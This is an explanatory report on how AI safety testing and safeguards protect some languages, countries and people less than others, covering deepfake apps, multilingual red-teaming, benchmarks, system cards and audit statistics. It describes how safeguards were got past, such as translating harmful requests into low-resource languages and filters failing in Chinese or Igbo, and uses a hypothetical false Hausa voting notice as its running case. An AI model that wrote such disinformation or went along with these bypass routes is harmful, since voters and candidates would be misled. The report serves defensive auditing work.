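Grok had safeguards that xAI could strengthen, but many other tools exist to make sexual images of real people, and their operators do not want to refuse such requests. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* distinguishes applications that advertise this purpose from general software that people can misuse, such as face-swapping apps. Better safety training at OpenAI or Google would not affect either kind of tool if it runs on other models.

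AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* cites an estimate by the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, that these tools have had 483 million downloads from Apple's app store alone and more than $122 million in revenue. Shultz adds that many undressing apps do not work on pictures of men because of the data their developers trained them on. This limitation may explain part of the gender gap in the Agora audits, along with whom people choose to attack.

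The audits are a poor test of commercial guardrails because they count what is on the websites and mostly cannot show which system made it. If a company blocked every sexual image of a politician, the totals might hardly change. Shultz and colleagues instead want to place duties on the businesses the tools depend on, including app stores, payment providers, website hosts and search engines.

### Removal deadlines, bans and rules for everyone

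The available remedies act at different points.

| Remedy | What sets it in motion | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Removal deadline | A report to the platform | Somebody has to find the image first |
| Seizure of a website | An investigation by the authorities | Search results can remain for months |
| EU ban on undressing apps | Enforcement by national regulators | Many countries were not ready, and many operators are outside the EU |
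| A generator's rule against sexual images of any real person | The request itself | It works only where a company enforces it |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms in the US to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Britain has the same deadline and India allows 24 hours, while the EU sets no fixed limit. In the Indian case before the Oversight Board, Meta closed the report unread after 48 hours, so a legal deadline could make a difference. Such a deadline covers councillors as well as ministers, but a councillor without staff may not learn of an image until it has spread widely.

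Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which X removed none of the reported non-consensual sexual content within three weeks, but quickly removed content after copyright complaints. They also cite research that found new US regulation had not reduced activity on three forums where people make sexual deepfakes.

Shultz found that politicians were no less exposed to sexual deepfakes in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes, and blames poor enforcement. But the study compared countries at a single point in time. Italy's law was only nine months old when the search took place, older images can stay online after a law passes, and someone in another country may have made them. Shultz's preliminary study of eight democracies, which searched only about two dozen websites, instead found that legislators were meaningfully less likely to appear in deepfakes where explicit laws existed.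 It is therefore uncertain whether these laws deter deepfakes. Fewer than half of countries have laws covering online abuse at all, according to a UN Women figure in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Combating non-consensual intimate imagery*.

Seizing a website can protect many people at once. Shortly before the national audit came out, prosecutors in Manhattan seized eight websites, which ended the exposure of 19 members of parliament, whether they were ministers or backbenchers. However, in the October audit, Google still returned results from recently seized sites for ten members of the European Parliament. Results for another ten came from a site that the authorities had seized almost four months earlier.

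The EU's ban aims to stop the images from being made. It prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their prior consent, as Heinz (2026) explains in *Is EU legislation protecting you from AI deepfakes?*. The Grok episode helped prompt the ban, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so there has been no time to measure its effect. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* found that only eight member states had named an authority to enforce it, and those authorities had limited powers until national laws passed. Shultz and colleagues want enforcement to cover gateway pages and the misuse of models that anyone can download.

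For commercial generators, a rule against sexual images of any real person is better than identity lists or opt-outs, because the harm doesn't depend on who is in the picture. The rule also blocks adults who want sexual pictures of themselves, but this probably affects few users. Of the 1,526 requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, only 57 came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture, and nobody could verify that they were.

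## How do red-teaming, benchmarks and company policy leave groups uncovered?

A company has to find a weakness before it can fix it, and companies look much harder in some languages and countries than in others. Suppose that shortly before a state election in northern Nigeria, a user asks a chatbot in Hausa to write a notice in the style of the electoral commission. The notice tells voters in one district that voting has been postponed by a week because Amina Bello, a candidate for the state assembly, has withdrawn. Both claims are false. Most AI companies would forbid this, but the chatbot might still write the notice, and the company could miss the problem at every step from listing harms to handling complaints.

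### Whose harms are on the list

Testers start from a list of harms. The list will probably include election misinformation, so any gap is more likely to be in the examples written under that heading. A team that thinks first of American elections will write tests about mail ballots and noncitizen voters, and may never try a Hausa notice about a withdrawn candidate in Kano.

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), 27 of which concern safety. It scores each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine features. The table shows how many of the safety benchmarks received each score on five of these features.

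| Feature | Systematic (2) | Partial (1) | Absent or minimal (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data written by native speakers | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| Harm categories from the local setting | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Dialects and mixed languages | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Measurement of over-blocking | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| Use in real products | 1 | 19 | 7 |

Twelve of the 27 benchmarks took their harm categories from elsewhere without adapting them. Even a benchmark that adapts its examples can keep foreign harm categories. CultureGuard, for instance, replaced US Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but left the categories alone. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, added seven categories, including regional separatism and misreadings of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. None of the seven appears in either of two widely used Western lists. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) goes further, with 25 types of harm for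 each country, derived from local institutions, platforms and laws.

A list of harms drawn up abroad would probably omit one that Hausa speakers have already encountered. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave users answers in Hausa that described toxic local products as safe. A tester who had never heard of the products could not have written the question. The research gives examples but no failure rate.

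Mustafa and Wu's scores depend partly on judgement. Mustafa scored all the benchmarks, and when Wu independently rescored 12 of them, the two gave the same score only 51% of the time, though they were within one point 92% of the time. They agreed most on local harm categories (0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) and much less on native data (0.21). They then clarified the definition of native data and rescored that feature.

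Some benchmarks' native-data scores are also too high. Of the 37 benchmarks, Mustafa and Wu class eight as fully native, two as fully translated, two as fully synthetic and 25 as mixtures. They count MultiJail as a mixture, although all its non-English prompts are translated from English. The count of two fully translated benchmarks therefore understates how much the field depends on translation.

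### Who writes the tests

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes tests of long conversations in which the company's policy experts write the scenarios and a Claude model plays the user. This should work for harms the experts know about. For cybersecurity, Anthropic also hired outside firms, one of which tested the model for about 74 hours and sent it more than 6,500 requests. A Hausa-speaking election observer could test the model on voting notices in the same way, and would know how the election commission words its announcements and which rumours people in the district would believe.

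Some projects have recruited local people. For the Aya red-teaming dataset, people wrote harmful prompts directly in eight languages, each labelled as a "global" or "local" harm. Developers can use these labels to check whether a model that refuses to help with a familiar scam also recognises an insult used in only one country.

The clearest evidence that translated tests miss unsafe answers comes from Indonesia. According to Mustafa and Wu, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave substantially more unsafe answers in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Translators normally use formal Indonesian, so these models would have scored well on a translated test.

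Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, helped build RabakBench, a benchmark of more than 5,000 examples based on Singlish, the local mixture of English, Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe how they took harmful content from the web, had language models write variations on it, and translated the results into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The team tested 13 filters with it, and Mustafa and Wu report the F1 scores of two.

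| Filter | Singlish | Lowest score that Mustafa and Wu cite |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.9% | 2.3% (Tamil) |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5% | 0.06% (Chinese) |

Amazon's filter had an F1 score of 0.06% in Chinese, which means it caught almost nothing. Chinese is a high-resource language, so a shortage of text cannot be the reason. Amazon may not have designed that version of the filter for Chinese, but a Singaporean company that tested it only in English or Singlish would not have noticed the failure.

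Other evidence for local tests is weaker than it looks. FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark built partly around ideas such as harmony and benevolence, drew unsafe answers from ChatGPT 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese-language benchmarks. Those two had simpler prompts, so FLAMES may have drawn more unsafe answers mainly because it was harder. Mustafa and Wu write that native-authored benchmarks "consistently surface vulnerabilities" that translated ones miss, but they cite IndoSafety and LinguaSafe, which they classify as mixtures rather than as purely native-authored.

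Test prompts written by native speakers can also leave groups uncovered if most of the writers come from one place. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. A panel of Hausa speakers recruited entirely in Kano, Nigeria, might similarly miss how people write Hausa in Niger.

### Research that does not name its language

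Companies can also draw on published safety research, but most of it is about English. For a 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops held between 2020 and 2024. They picked papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and discarded 28% as irrelevant. Of the 218 that remain in their yearly counts, 169 (78%) studied only English. Of these English-only papers, 50.6% didn't name the language they studied, whereas all the papers that covered other languages did. A developer who reads that a new method makes models refuse harmful requests more reliably may therefore not realise that it was tested only in English.

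Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap, in which English-only papers outnumbered others by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. The English-only share did not rise, however, going from six of seven papers in 2020 to 118 of 153, or 77%, in 2024. The survey may undercount work on other languages, because a paper about hate speech in Hausa might never use the word "safety".

Even so, the imbalance is too large for these flaws to explain. Chinese came second, with only about a tenth as many papers as English. The survey's chart of languages includes Swahili and Zulu but not Hausa. Less-studied languages also tend to appear only in large comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in one paper, which covered about 30 languages and so had little room to examine how harm works in any of them.

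A company that tests its model in Hausa will probably start by translating an English benchmark. The translator might leave the names unchanged, so that a Hausa prompt is about a candidate called "John Miller" withdrawing from an election. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) warns that English names in translated prompts produce mixed-language text and make safety tests less effective. Keeping the English name also changes who is at risk, so the test no longer shows whether the model protects a Nigerian candidate.

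Better translation solves only part of the problem. LinguaSafe combined machine translation with rewriting by language models and human corrections. This cut errors from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay, but the harm categories were still Western.

### What system cards report

Before releasing a model, the large companies usually publish a system card with the results of their safety tests. The table shows the languages that Anthropic used in some of its tests of Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. Results for harmful and harmless requests are for the model alone, and those in brackets are for the consumer app, claude.ai.

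| Test | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | 94.67% harmless answers (99.53%) |
| Harmless requests in the same areas | The same seven | 0% refused (0.34%) |
| 300 harmful election requests | Not stated | 99.67% harmless answers (100%) |
| 300 harmless election requests | Not stated | 0% refused (0%) |
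| General knowledge | 42, including Yoruba and Igbo | 94.0% correct |

Anthropic thus tested the model's knowledge in six times as many languages as its handling of harmful requests. None of the seven languages in the safety test is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure. The election test is the most relevant to the Hausa notice, and its results are excellent. In one example, the model agreed to write a novel scene about a deceptive phone call on polling locations but left out the script, because it would work just as well in real life. However, Anthropic based the prompts on patterns in real use and did not say which languages or countries the prompts covered. If few people use Claude in Hausa, few of the patterns will have come from Nigeria.

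Anthropic pooled the results for the seven languages into one figure, which could hide a weak language. If each language had the same number of prompts,

lowest possible score in one language = 7 × average − 6 × 100%

The model alone averaged 94.67% across seven languages, so it could have scored as low as about 63% in one of them if it scored perfectly in the other six. The same calculation for claude.ai gives a minimum of about 97%, so none of the seven can have done badly there, but neither average measures performance in Hausa.

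According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built its main safety tests for the model from difficult real conversations in which its earlier models had not given ideal answers. This keeps the tests close to what users ask, but it can also leave out problems the company has overlooked. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 is in Hausa. A random sample of 1,000 would more likely than not contain none. OpenAI looks for hard cases instead of sampling at random, but a person or automated system still has to recognise that an answer in Hausa was poor.

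OpenAI tested separately how its model treats users under 18, and Anthropic tested for stereotypes about traits such as age, race, gender and disability. Neither test measures whether a model protects a district candidate as well as it protects a president.

Yong and colleagues report that Meta, Cohere and OpenAI have described safety training or red-teaming in several languages, but they consider these efforts limited. In 2025, few reports on leading models described such work at all, so Anthropic's list of seven languages is more informative than what most developers had disclosed by then.

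### Release, monitoring and complaints

Companies can release a model with known weaknesses if they have another way to limit them. Without extra instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to harmful requests less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5 (94.67% against 96.34%). Anthropic released it anyway, and on claude.ai the system prompt (standing instructions from the company) more than made up the difference. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes implied self-harm was a useful way to cope, so the company added instructions against this before launch, which partly solved the problem.

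Nobody can write such an instruction for a failure the tests did not reveal. The claude.ai instructions also do not automatically protect people who use another company's product. If a Nigerian news site builds an app on the model, its developers have to write their own instructions.

The formal thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards apply to much larger dangers. Anthropic's main framework covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and OpenAI strengthened its protections because GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Even a model that fulfilled every request for a false voting notice in Hausa would not cross such a threshold.

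After release, companies rely on automated monitoring and on complaints. Monitoring has the same weaknesses as any other filter in languages it handles poorly, and it can also raise too many alarms. Mustafa and Wu cite a test of filters that flag text a model scores as statistically unusual, on the theory that attacks tend to be unusual. These filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of those in mixed languages. If a monitoring system raised alarms at that rate in Hausa, reviewers would be unlikely to pick out the false notice.

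Little public evidence shows how well any benchmark predicts performance at this stage. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, only S-Eval had been validated in production, and the benchmarks most firmly based on local culture were among the least tested in practice.

Complaints are unlikely to help, because the user who asked for the notice got what he wanted and has no reason to report it. Bello and the voters see only the finished text on their phones, and may not know that a chatbot wrote it or which company to contact. OpenAI tests its models on conversations users have flagged for factual errors, but this requires a user who notices the error and wants it fixed.

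If Bello does reach the company, someone there has to read Hausa and check whether she has really withdrawn. Press coverage can speed up a company's response, as it did with xAI's limits on Grok and Meta's automatic blocking of a sexual deepfake. A false notice in one Nigerian district would probably get no international coverage, and might be out of date before a local reporter traced it.

### The argument over priorities

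Companies have good reasons to concentrate on a few languages and on the most severe harms. A flaw in English can affect far more users than the same flaw in Hausa. Help with a biological weapon could kill many thousands of people, whereas the notice might make one candidate lose a seat. Qualified testers are also scarce. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions to assemble and still has fewer than 200 examples of hate speech in some of them. A rushed Hausa test could give false reassurance, which may be worse than no test at all.

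One reply is that anyone who can translate can exploit a gap in any language, so the number of Hausa speakers is a poor measure of the risk. In 2023 research that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. The gap has since narrowed in the largest models, which weakens the argument, but it still applies to smaller ones.

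The reply is more convincing for some harms than for others. Instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous after someone translates them back into English, so a company that puts severe harms first has a strong reason to test for them in every language its model can read. The Hausa notice is useful only against people who read Hausa. The case for testing it has to rest on what Hausa-speaking voters and candidates are owed, and many of them have never used the product, so they aren't counted when languages are ranked by number of users.

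A shortage of experts is a weaker argument against small benchmarks than against large ones. Professionals who adapted prompts for RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages, earned between $19 and $54 an hour. If adapting one election prompt takes 15 minutes, a Hausa version of a 300-prompt test would cost about $4,050 at the highest rate, and versions in 42 languages would cost about $170,000. Grading the answers and finding people who know the local election rules would add to this, but a large AI company could easily afford it. Mustafa and Wu argue that the necessary expertise is widely spread, but that there is usually no institution to organise and fund the work.

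Companies could also defend their reliance on the press because journalists check stories before publishing them, and a failure that makes the news has often harmed someone already. But reporters, like AI companies, pay more attention to some countries and people than to others. If a company fixes what the press reports, a senator whose fake withdrawal makes national news may get a safeguard within days, while the same flaw remains unfixed for Bello. A company could reduce this bias by checking whether each fix for a reported failure also works in other languages and for people nobody has written about.

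## How can an audit measure uneven protection?

An audit could use matched tests, which change one feature of a request at a time, to catch a failure like the false Hausa voting notice before it misleads anyone. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot and its image generator protect people in Kenya as well as in the United States, in Swahili as well as in English, and little-known women politicians as well as famous men.

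### Separating country from language

To separate the effect of language from the effect of country, an auditor needs to test requests about both the US and Kenya in both English and Swahili. Comparing only English requests about the US with Swahili requests about Kenya could reveal a gap but not explain it, because the language and the country change together. English requests about Kenya are also realistic, since English is an official language there. The table shows invented refusal rates for harmful requests.

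| Language of the request | About the US | About Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 88% |
| Swahili | 90% | 78% |

Changing the country from the US to Kenya in English requests lowers the refusal rate by seven percentage points. Changing the language from English to Swahili in requests about the US lowers it by five. Together, these effects account for 12 points of the 17-point gap between English requests about the US and Swahili requests about Kenya. The other five points appear only when both the country and the language change. Comparing only English requests about the US with Swahili requests about Kenya would have revealed the 17-point gap, but not whether the company should add Swahili training, Kenyan examples or both.

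*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger version of this design. The researchers collected false claims that had circulated in eight regions, turned them into 440 requests for news articles, and translated every request into eight languages. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 69% of the requested false articles about Nigeria when asked in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali. To isolate the effect of country, the researchers then replaced the country, city or person in each request with one from each of 195 countries. In English, Llama wrote 65.6% of the false articles about the US and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. Translation cannot explain that gap, because the language and the templates were the same.

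Fame might explain part of the uneven protection. The researchers picked politicians and other public figures at random from Wikidata, a public database, and do not describe matching them by prominence, but only about a fifth of the templates named such a person. Swapping countries can also turn a false claim into a true one, though two researchers who checked 50 of the resulting requests agreed that only two could be true.

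### Writing the requests

Each harmful request needs a harmless partner on the same topic and in the same format. If the harmful request is for a notice that wrongly moves polling day in Kisumu, its partner could ask for a notice with the correct date. If a chatbot refuses both, it is avoiding the topic of elections rather than detecting the false date. Khan and colleagues added 400 requests for articles about true claims, taken from the same fact-checking sites as the false ones. On its own, Llama wrote nearly all the articles about true claims. When the team made it check claims with a web search first, it wrote far fewer articles about false claims but also fewer about true ones, a drawback that a test using only false claims would have missed.

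Auditors also have to check that the "harmful" requests are harmful. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate the wording of MultiJail's 315 prompts, and it classified 45 as benign or open to a benign reading. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. If those ratings are right, a model that behaved perfectly would refuse only about 86% of the set. Whether a request is harmful can also depend on local law. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint test by government AI institutes, the Canadian reviewers found that a Cantonese request meant to test copyright violations was harmless in Canada, because the copyright on T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" had expired there.

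For the matched set, one translator can write the Swahili version and another can translate it back into English without seeing the original. This should catch errors like MultiJail's mistranslated question about hot-wiring a car. Kenyan writers should then add requests based on local rumours, scams and insults, which a translated set would miss.

The local requests are better for finding failures than for measuring gaps. If a chatbot fails more often on the Kenyan set than on one by American writers, the Kenyan writers may have written harder requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of how often attacks succeed have this kind of flaw. Test sets can also differ in quality. In a hate-speech competition that Mustafa and Wu describe, the best system scored higher in Bodo, a low-resource Indian language,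 than in English (F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.81). The organisers partly credit the quality of the Bodo data, on which annotators agreed more often.

An auditor can reduce this problem by translating the Kenyan requests into English and the American ones into Swahili. Khan and colleagues did something similar with claims from all eight regions, so English was not the original language of every request. The auditor should still report the matched and local sets separately.

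### Measuring fame and comparing women with men

No single measure of fame works for everyone from a president to a town councillor.

| Measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | Public, and available by month and language | A scandal can inflate them, and many local politicians have no article |
| Press mentions | Cover people without a Wikipedia article | Databases often miss small or non-English newspapers, and people share names |
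| Office held | Easy to verify | Ignores fame from outside politics |

Office alone would have put Gráinne Seoige, the broadcaster who stood in Galway, among the unknowns. A reasonable approach is to group people by office and then use page views and press mentions to check the groups. The median month is a better guide than the average, because one week of scandal affects it less. Page views are also very unequal, so it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale:

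fame score = log₁₀(median monthly page views + 1)

On this scale, going from 100 to 1,000 views counts about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. An auditor testing an image generator should also look at page views from before the model's training ended, because a politician who became famous last month may have few pictures in the training data.

To measure differences by gender, an audit needs to compare equally famous men and women, because famous politicians are more often men in many countries. Suppose an image generator refuses 90% of harmful requests about famous politicians and 60% of those about less famous ones, regardless of gender. An audit that ignored fame could then wrongly conclude that the generator protects men better because they are men.

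| Invented group | Famous | Less famous | Refusal rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 80 people, 90% refused | 20 people, 60% refused | 84% |
| 100 women | 20 people, 90% refused | 80 people, 60% refused | 66% |

The overall rates differ by 18 points, although the generator treats men and women of equal fame identically. To test whether gender itself matters, the auditor can pair each woman with a man from the same country who holds a similar office and has similar page views. The unadjusted gap is still worth reporting because the women are less protected. But the way to fix it is to protect less famous people better, which a rule about gender would not do. If the press also covers women less than men in the same jobs, matching by fame removes part of a real disadvantage from the comparison, which is another reason to report both the matched and unadjusted gaps.

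The number of people an audit covers matters as well as the number of requests. An auditor who sends a hundred requests about each of five councillors will learn a lot about those five but little about councillors in general. Sony AI's benchmark, for example, included only 46 real people.

### Ethical limits

Testing a safeguard can cause the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent, so an auditor should use only invented people or people who have agreed to take part, including in any uploaded photographs. Invented people work well for testing false voting notices, but they cannot show how a system treats fame, since nobody has heard of them. That part of the audit needs consenting politicians at several levels. They may be hard to recruit, so the comparison by fame and gender will probably include too few people to detect anything but large gaps.

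The auditor should never request sexual images of real people, even to confirm that a generator refuses. If the safeguard failed, the audit would create a sexual deepfake. Consent does not solve this, because the image could leak or remain on the company's servers. The auditor can test related rules with consenting people in scenes that are compromising but not sexual, such as taking a bribe. For sexual deepfakes, the evidence has to come from the company's records, victims' reports and studies of existing images.

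Requests that got past a safeguard should stay private, because other people could copy them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on help with weapons and serious cyberattacks, recommends disclosing methods and overall results while keeping sensitive test items private. Privacy also keeps the requests out of training data, and a model trained on them would get unreliable scores on later tests. However, it makes the audit harder for outsiders to repeat. The auditor can help by publishing the harmless requests and sharing the rest with the company and with other researchers under an agreement.

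The people who read the answers need protection too. The native speakers who helped Zhang and colleagues were volunteers who knew in advance about the harmful content and could stop at any time.

### How many requests are enough

The number of requests depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect. For two separate groups, the usual approximation is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

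Here n is the number of independent requests in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The value z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. The value z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real gap, called power, and is 0.84 for 80%. For a fall from 95% to 90%,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

By the same calculation, the auditor also needs about 430 harmless requests per group to detect a rise in over-blocking from 5% to 10%. Testing all four combinations of country and language would take about 3,440 requests in total. The extra five points in the Kenyan example appear only when both country and language change, and confirming them would take about 1,300 harmful requests for each combination.

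An audit that makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the comparisons are independent and no real gaps exist. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which raises z₁ to 3.02 and the requirement to about 820.

| Fall in refusal rate | Requests per group, one comparison | Requests per group, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 93% | about 2,200 | about 4,200 |
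| 95% to 90% | about 430 | about 820 |
| 95% to 85% | about 140 | about 260 |
| 95% to 75% | about 50 | about 90 |

The test of Yoruba, Igala and other West African languages used 14 requests per language. With that few, it could reliably have detected only a drop of roughly 40 percentage points or more from a rate of 95%.

Large tests need the correction too. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a free software library for such calculations, to re-analyse the scores of nine models on a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. The library includes Holm's method, which is as strict as simple division for the strongest result but less strict for the rest, so it misses fewer real gaps.

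Matched requests can reduce the number needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. Suppose a chatbot refuses only the English version in 7% of pairs and only the Swahili version in 2%. The fall is still five points, but

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05²) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 275 pairs

The saving is larger when the two versions usually get the same result. The auditor won't know in advance how often that happens, so 430 is the safer number for planning.

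### Why ten runs are not ten requests

Chatbots can answer the same request differently each time, so the auditor should send each one several times. But if a chatbot always refuses a certain request, the tenth refusal adds almost nothing to the first. The number of independent requests that repeated runs are worth is

effective number = (requests × runs) ÷ [1 + (runs − 1) × ρ]

where ρ measures how alike the runs of one request are. It is 1 if the result never changes and 0 if one run tells the auditor nothing about the next. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, different randomness settings of the same model typically agreed at about 0.59 on a similar scale, so 0.6 is a plausible guess. In that case, 43 requests with ten runs each produce 430 answers but are worth only about 67 independent requests.

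Repeated runs can still save writers and translators some work. With ρ at 0.6, about 525 requests run ten times each can replace the 820 requests, run once each, needed for 20 comparisons. Even with unlimited runs, the auditor would need about 490 requests. *CyclicJudge* (2026) likewise found that adding distinct test scenarios always reduces the total variance.

Translations of one request are not independent either. In Miller's example, a maths test has 250 questions in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gives a standard error, a measure of uncertainty, of 0.86 points, while treating each question and its translations as one cluster gives 1.62 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. For data with several paraphrases of each question,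 it estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions. An auditor can do the same with requests, and with people in a test of fame.

Miller advises against lowering the chatbot's randomness setting to get steadier answers, because this changes the behaviour under study.

### Sorting the answers and checking the judge

The auditor needs at least four labels for the model's responses: refusal, harmful answer, safe and relevant answer, and failure to understand. The government institutes added a "not applicable" label for edge cases during their joint test, and later recommended separate labels for invented facts, off-topic replies, gibberish and mixed-language text.

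Refusals also take different forms in different languages. The institutes' reviewers noted that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided rejecting requests directly, which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, the models sometimes advised the user against an action or steered them towards a legal alternative without saying that they were refusing. Auditors should instruct the people or software sorting the answers to count these indirect responses as refusals.

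Zhang and colleagues removed failures to understand from the total before calculating the unsafe-response rate:

corrected rate = harmful answers ÷ (all answers − invalid answers − technical blocks − failures to understand)

Version C of the invented Yoruba chatbot, described in the first section, gave 10 harmful answers and 60 unusable replies to 100 harmful requests. Excluding the unusable replies raises its rate of harmful answers from 10% to 25%. An audit should report both rates, because the first describes what users currently get and the second is a better warning of what might happen as the chatbot's Yoruba improves.

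An auditor with thousands of answers to grade will probably use an AI judge, whose accuracy can vary by language. In the joint government test, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in English. Judges may be even less accurate on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one AI judge disagreed with human reviewers in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23–41%.

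An inaccurate judge can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests in both English and Telugu. The judge labels 98% of English answers correctly and 85% of Telugu ones, whether or not they are refusals. It will report refusal rates of 93.2% in English and 81.5% in Telugu, a false gap of almost 12 points. If native speakers have measured the judge's errors, the auditor can undo this:

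true rate = (measured rate + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of real refusals that the judge labels correctly, and b is the share of other answers that it labels correctly. For Telugu, (0.815 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.95.

Real errors are less symmetrical. The government testers' judge most often erred by rating an answer as safe when it opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. A judge that makes this mistake more often in Telugu would hide a real gap instead of creating a false one. The auditor therefore has to measure a and b separately in every language, including English.

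About 200 answers per language are enough to estimate a judge's accuracy to within five points if that accuracy is around 85%. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 per language, which gives a margin of about 13 points. The sample should include many answers that the judge labelled harmful, because a random sample from a safe chatbot would contain few. The auditor then has to weight the results to match the full set. At least two native speakers should label each answer without seeing the judge's label. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that never compared their judge with humans, and one in which GPT-4 agreed with people much less in Bengali and Odia.

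The choice of judge also affects the overall result. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the unsafe-response rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. To avoid favouritism, the government testers used a judge from a different family than the models they tested. Khan and colleagues had Llama judge its own answers in their 195-country test. Llama had matched human labels 89.9% of the time in an earlier check, but a 10% error rate is large compared with some of the gaps between countries.

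### Testing the right product at the right time

A chatbot's app and its developer version can have different safeguards, as the Gemini app's election filter showed in 2024. An auditor therefore has to test the app to learn what voters experience. To find the cause of a failure, the auditor also has to test the model and its filters separately, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. In the study by Khan and colleagues, a test of the model alone would have missed the filter's weakness in Igbo. GPT-4o wrote fewer false articles in Igbo than in several other languages, but the filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 9.1% of the false-claim requests in Igbo, compared with 42.6% in English.

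Companies can also change their safeguards during an audit. If the auditor tests English one Monday and Swahili the next, an update between the two tests will look like a language gap. Testing all the groups in random order over the same few days prevents this. The auditor should record the date and model version for each answer, and repeat a small fixed set of requests throughout the audit to detect changes. Some variation will remain even without an update. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites research in which technical differences between runs shifted accuracy by several points, even with the randomness setting at zero.

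An auditor can check the analysis by running it on groups that have no real gap between them. The auditor repeatedly splits the English requests about the US into two random halves and compares the halves as if they were different groups. If much more than 5% of these splits show a "significant" gap, the analysis is flawed.

### Summarising the results

An average can make a system look safe for everyone even if it protects one group badly. The table shows the share of harmful requests that three invented chatbots refuse in four languages, with each language's share of users in brackets.

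| Chatbot | English (80%) | Spanish (15%) | Swahili (4%) | Hausa (1%) | Average weighted by users | Worst group | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 94% | 85% | 60% | 94.9% | 60% | 36 points |
| B | 70% | 70% | 68% | 68% | 69.9% | 68% | 2 points |
| C | 92% | 91% | 88% | 84% | 91.6% | 84% | 8 points |

Each summary ranks a different chatbot first. A has the best weighted average, even though it fails on 40% of harmful requests in Hausa, because Hausa speakers are only 1% of its users. The average describes the typical user's experience, but it leaves out people who never use the product. B has the smallest gap between best and worst because it protects everyone almost equally badly. A company could narrow this gap by weakening its English safeguards.

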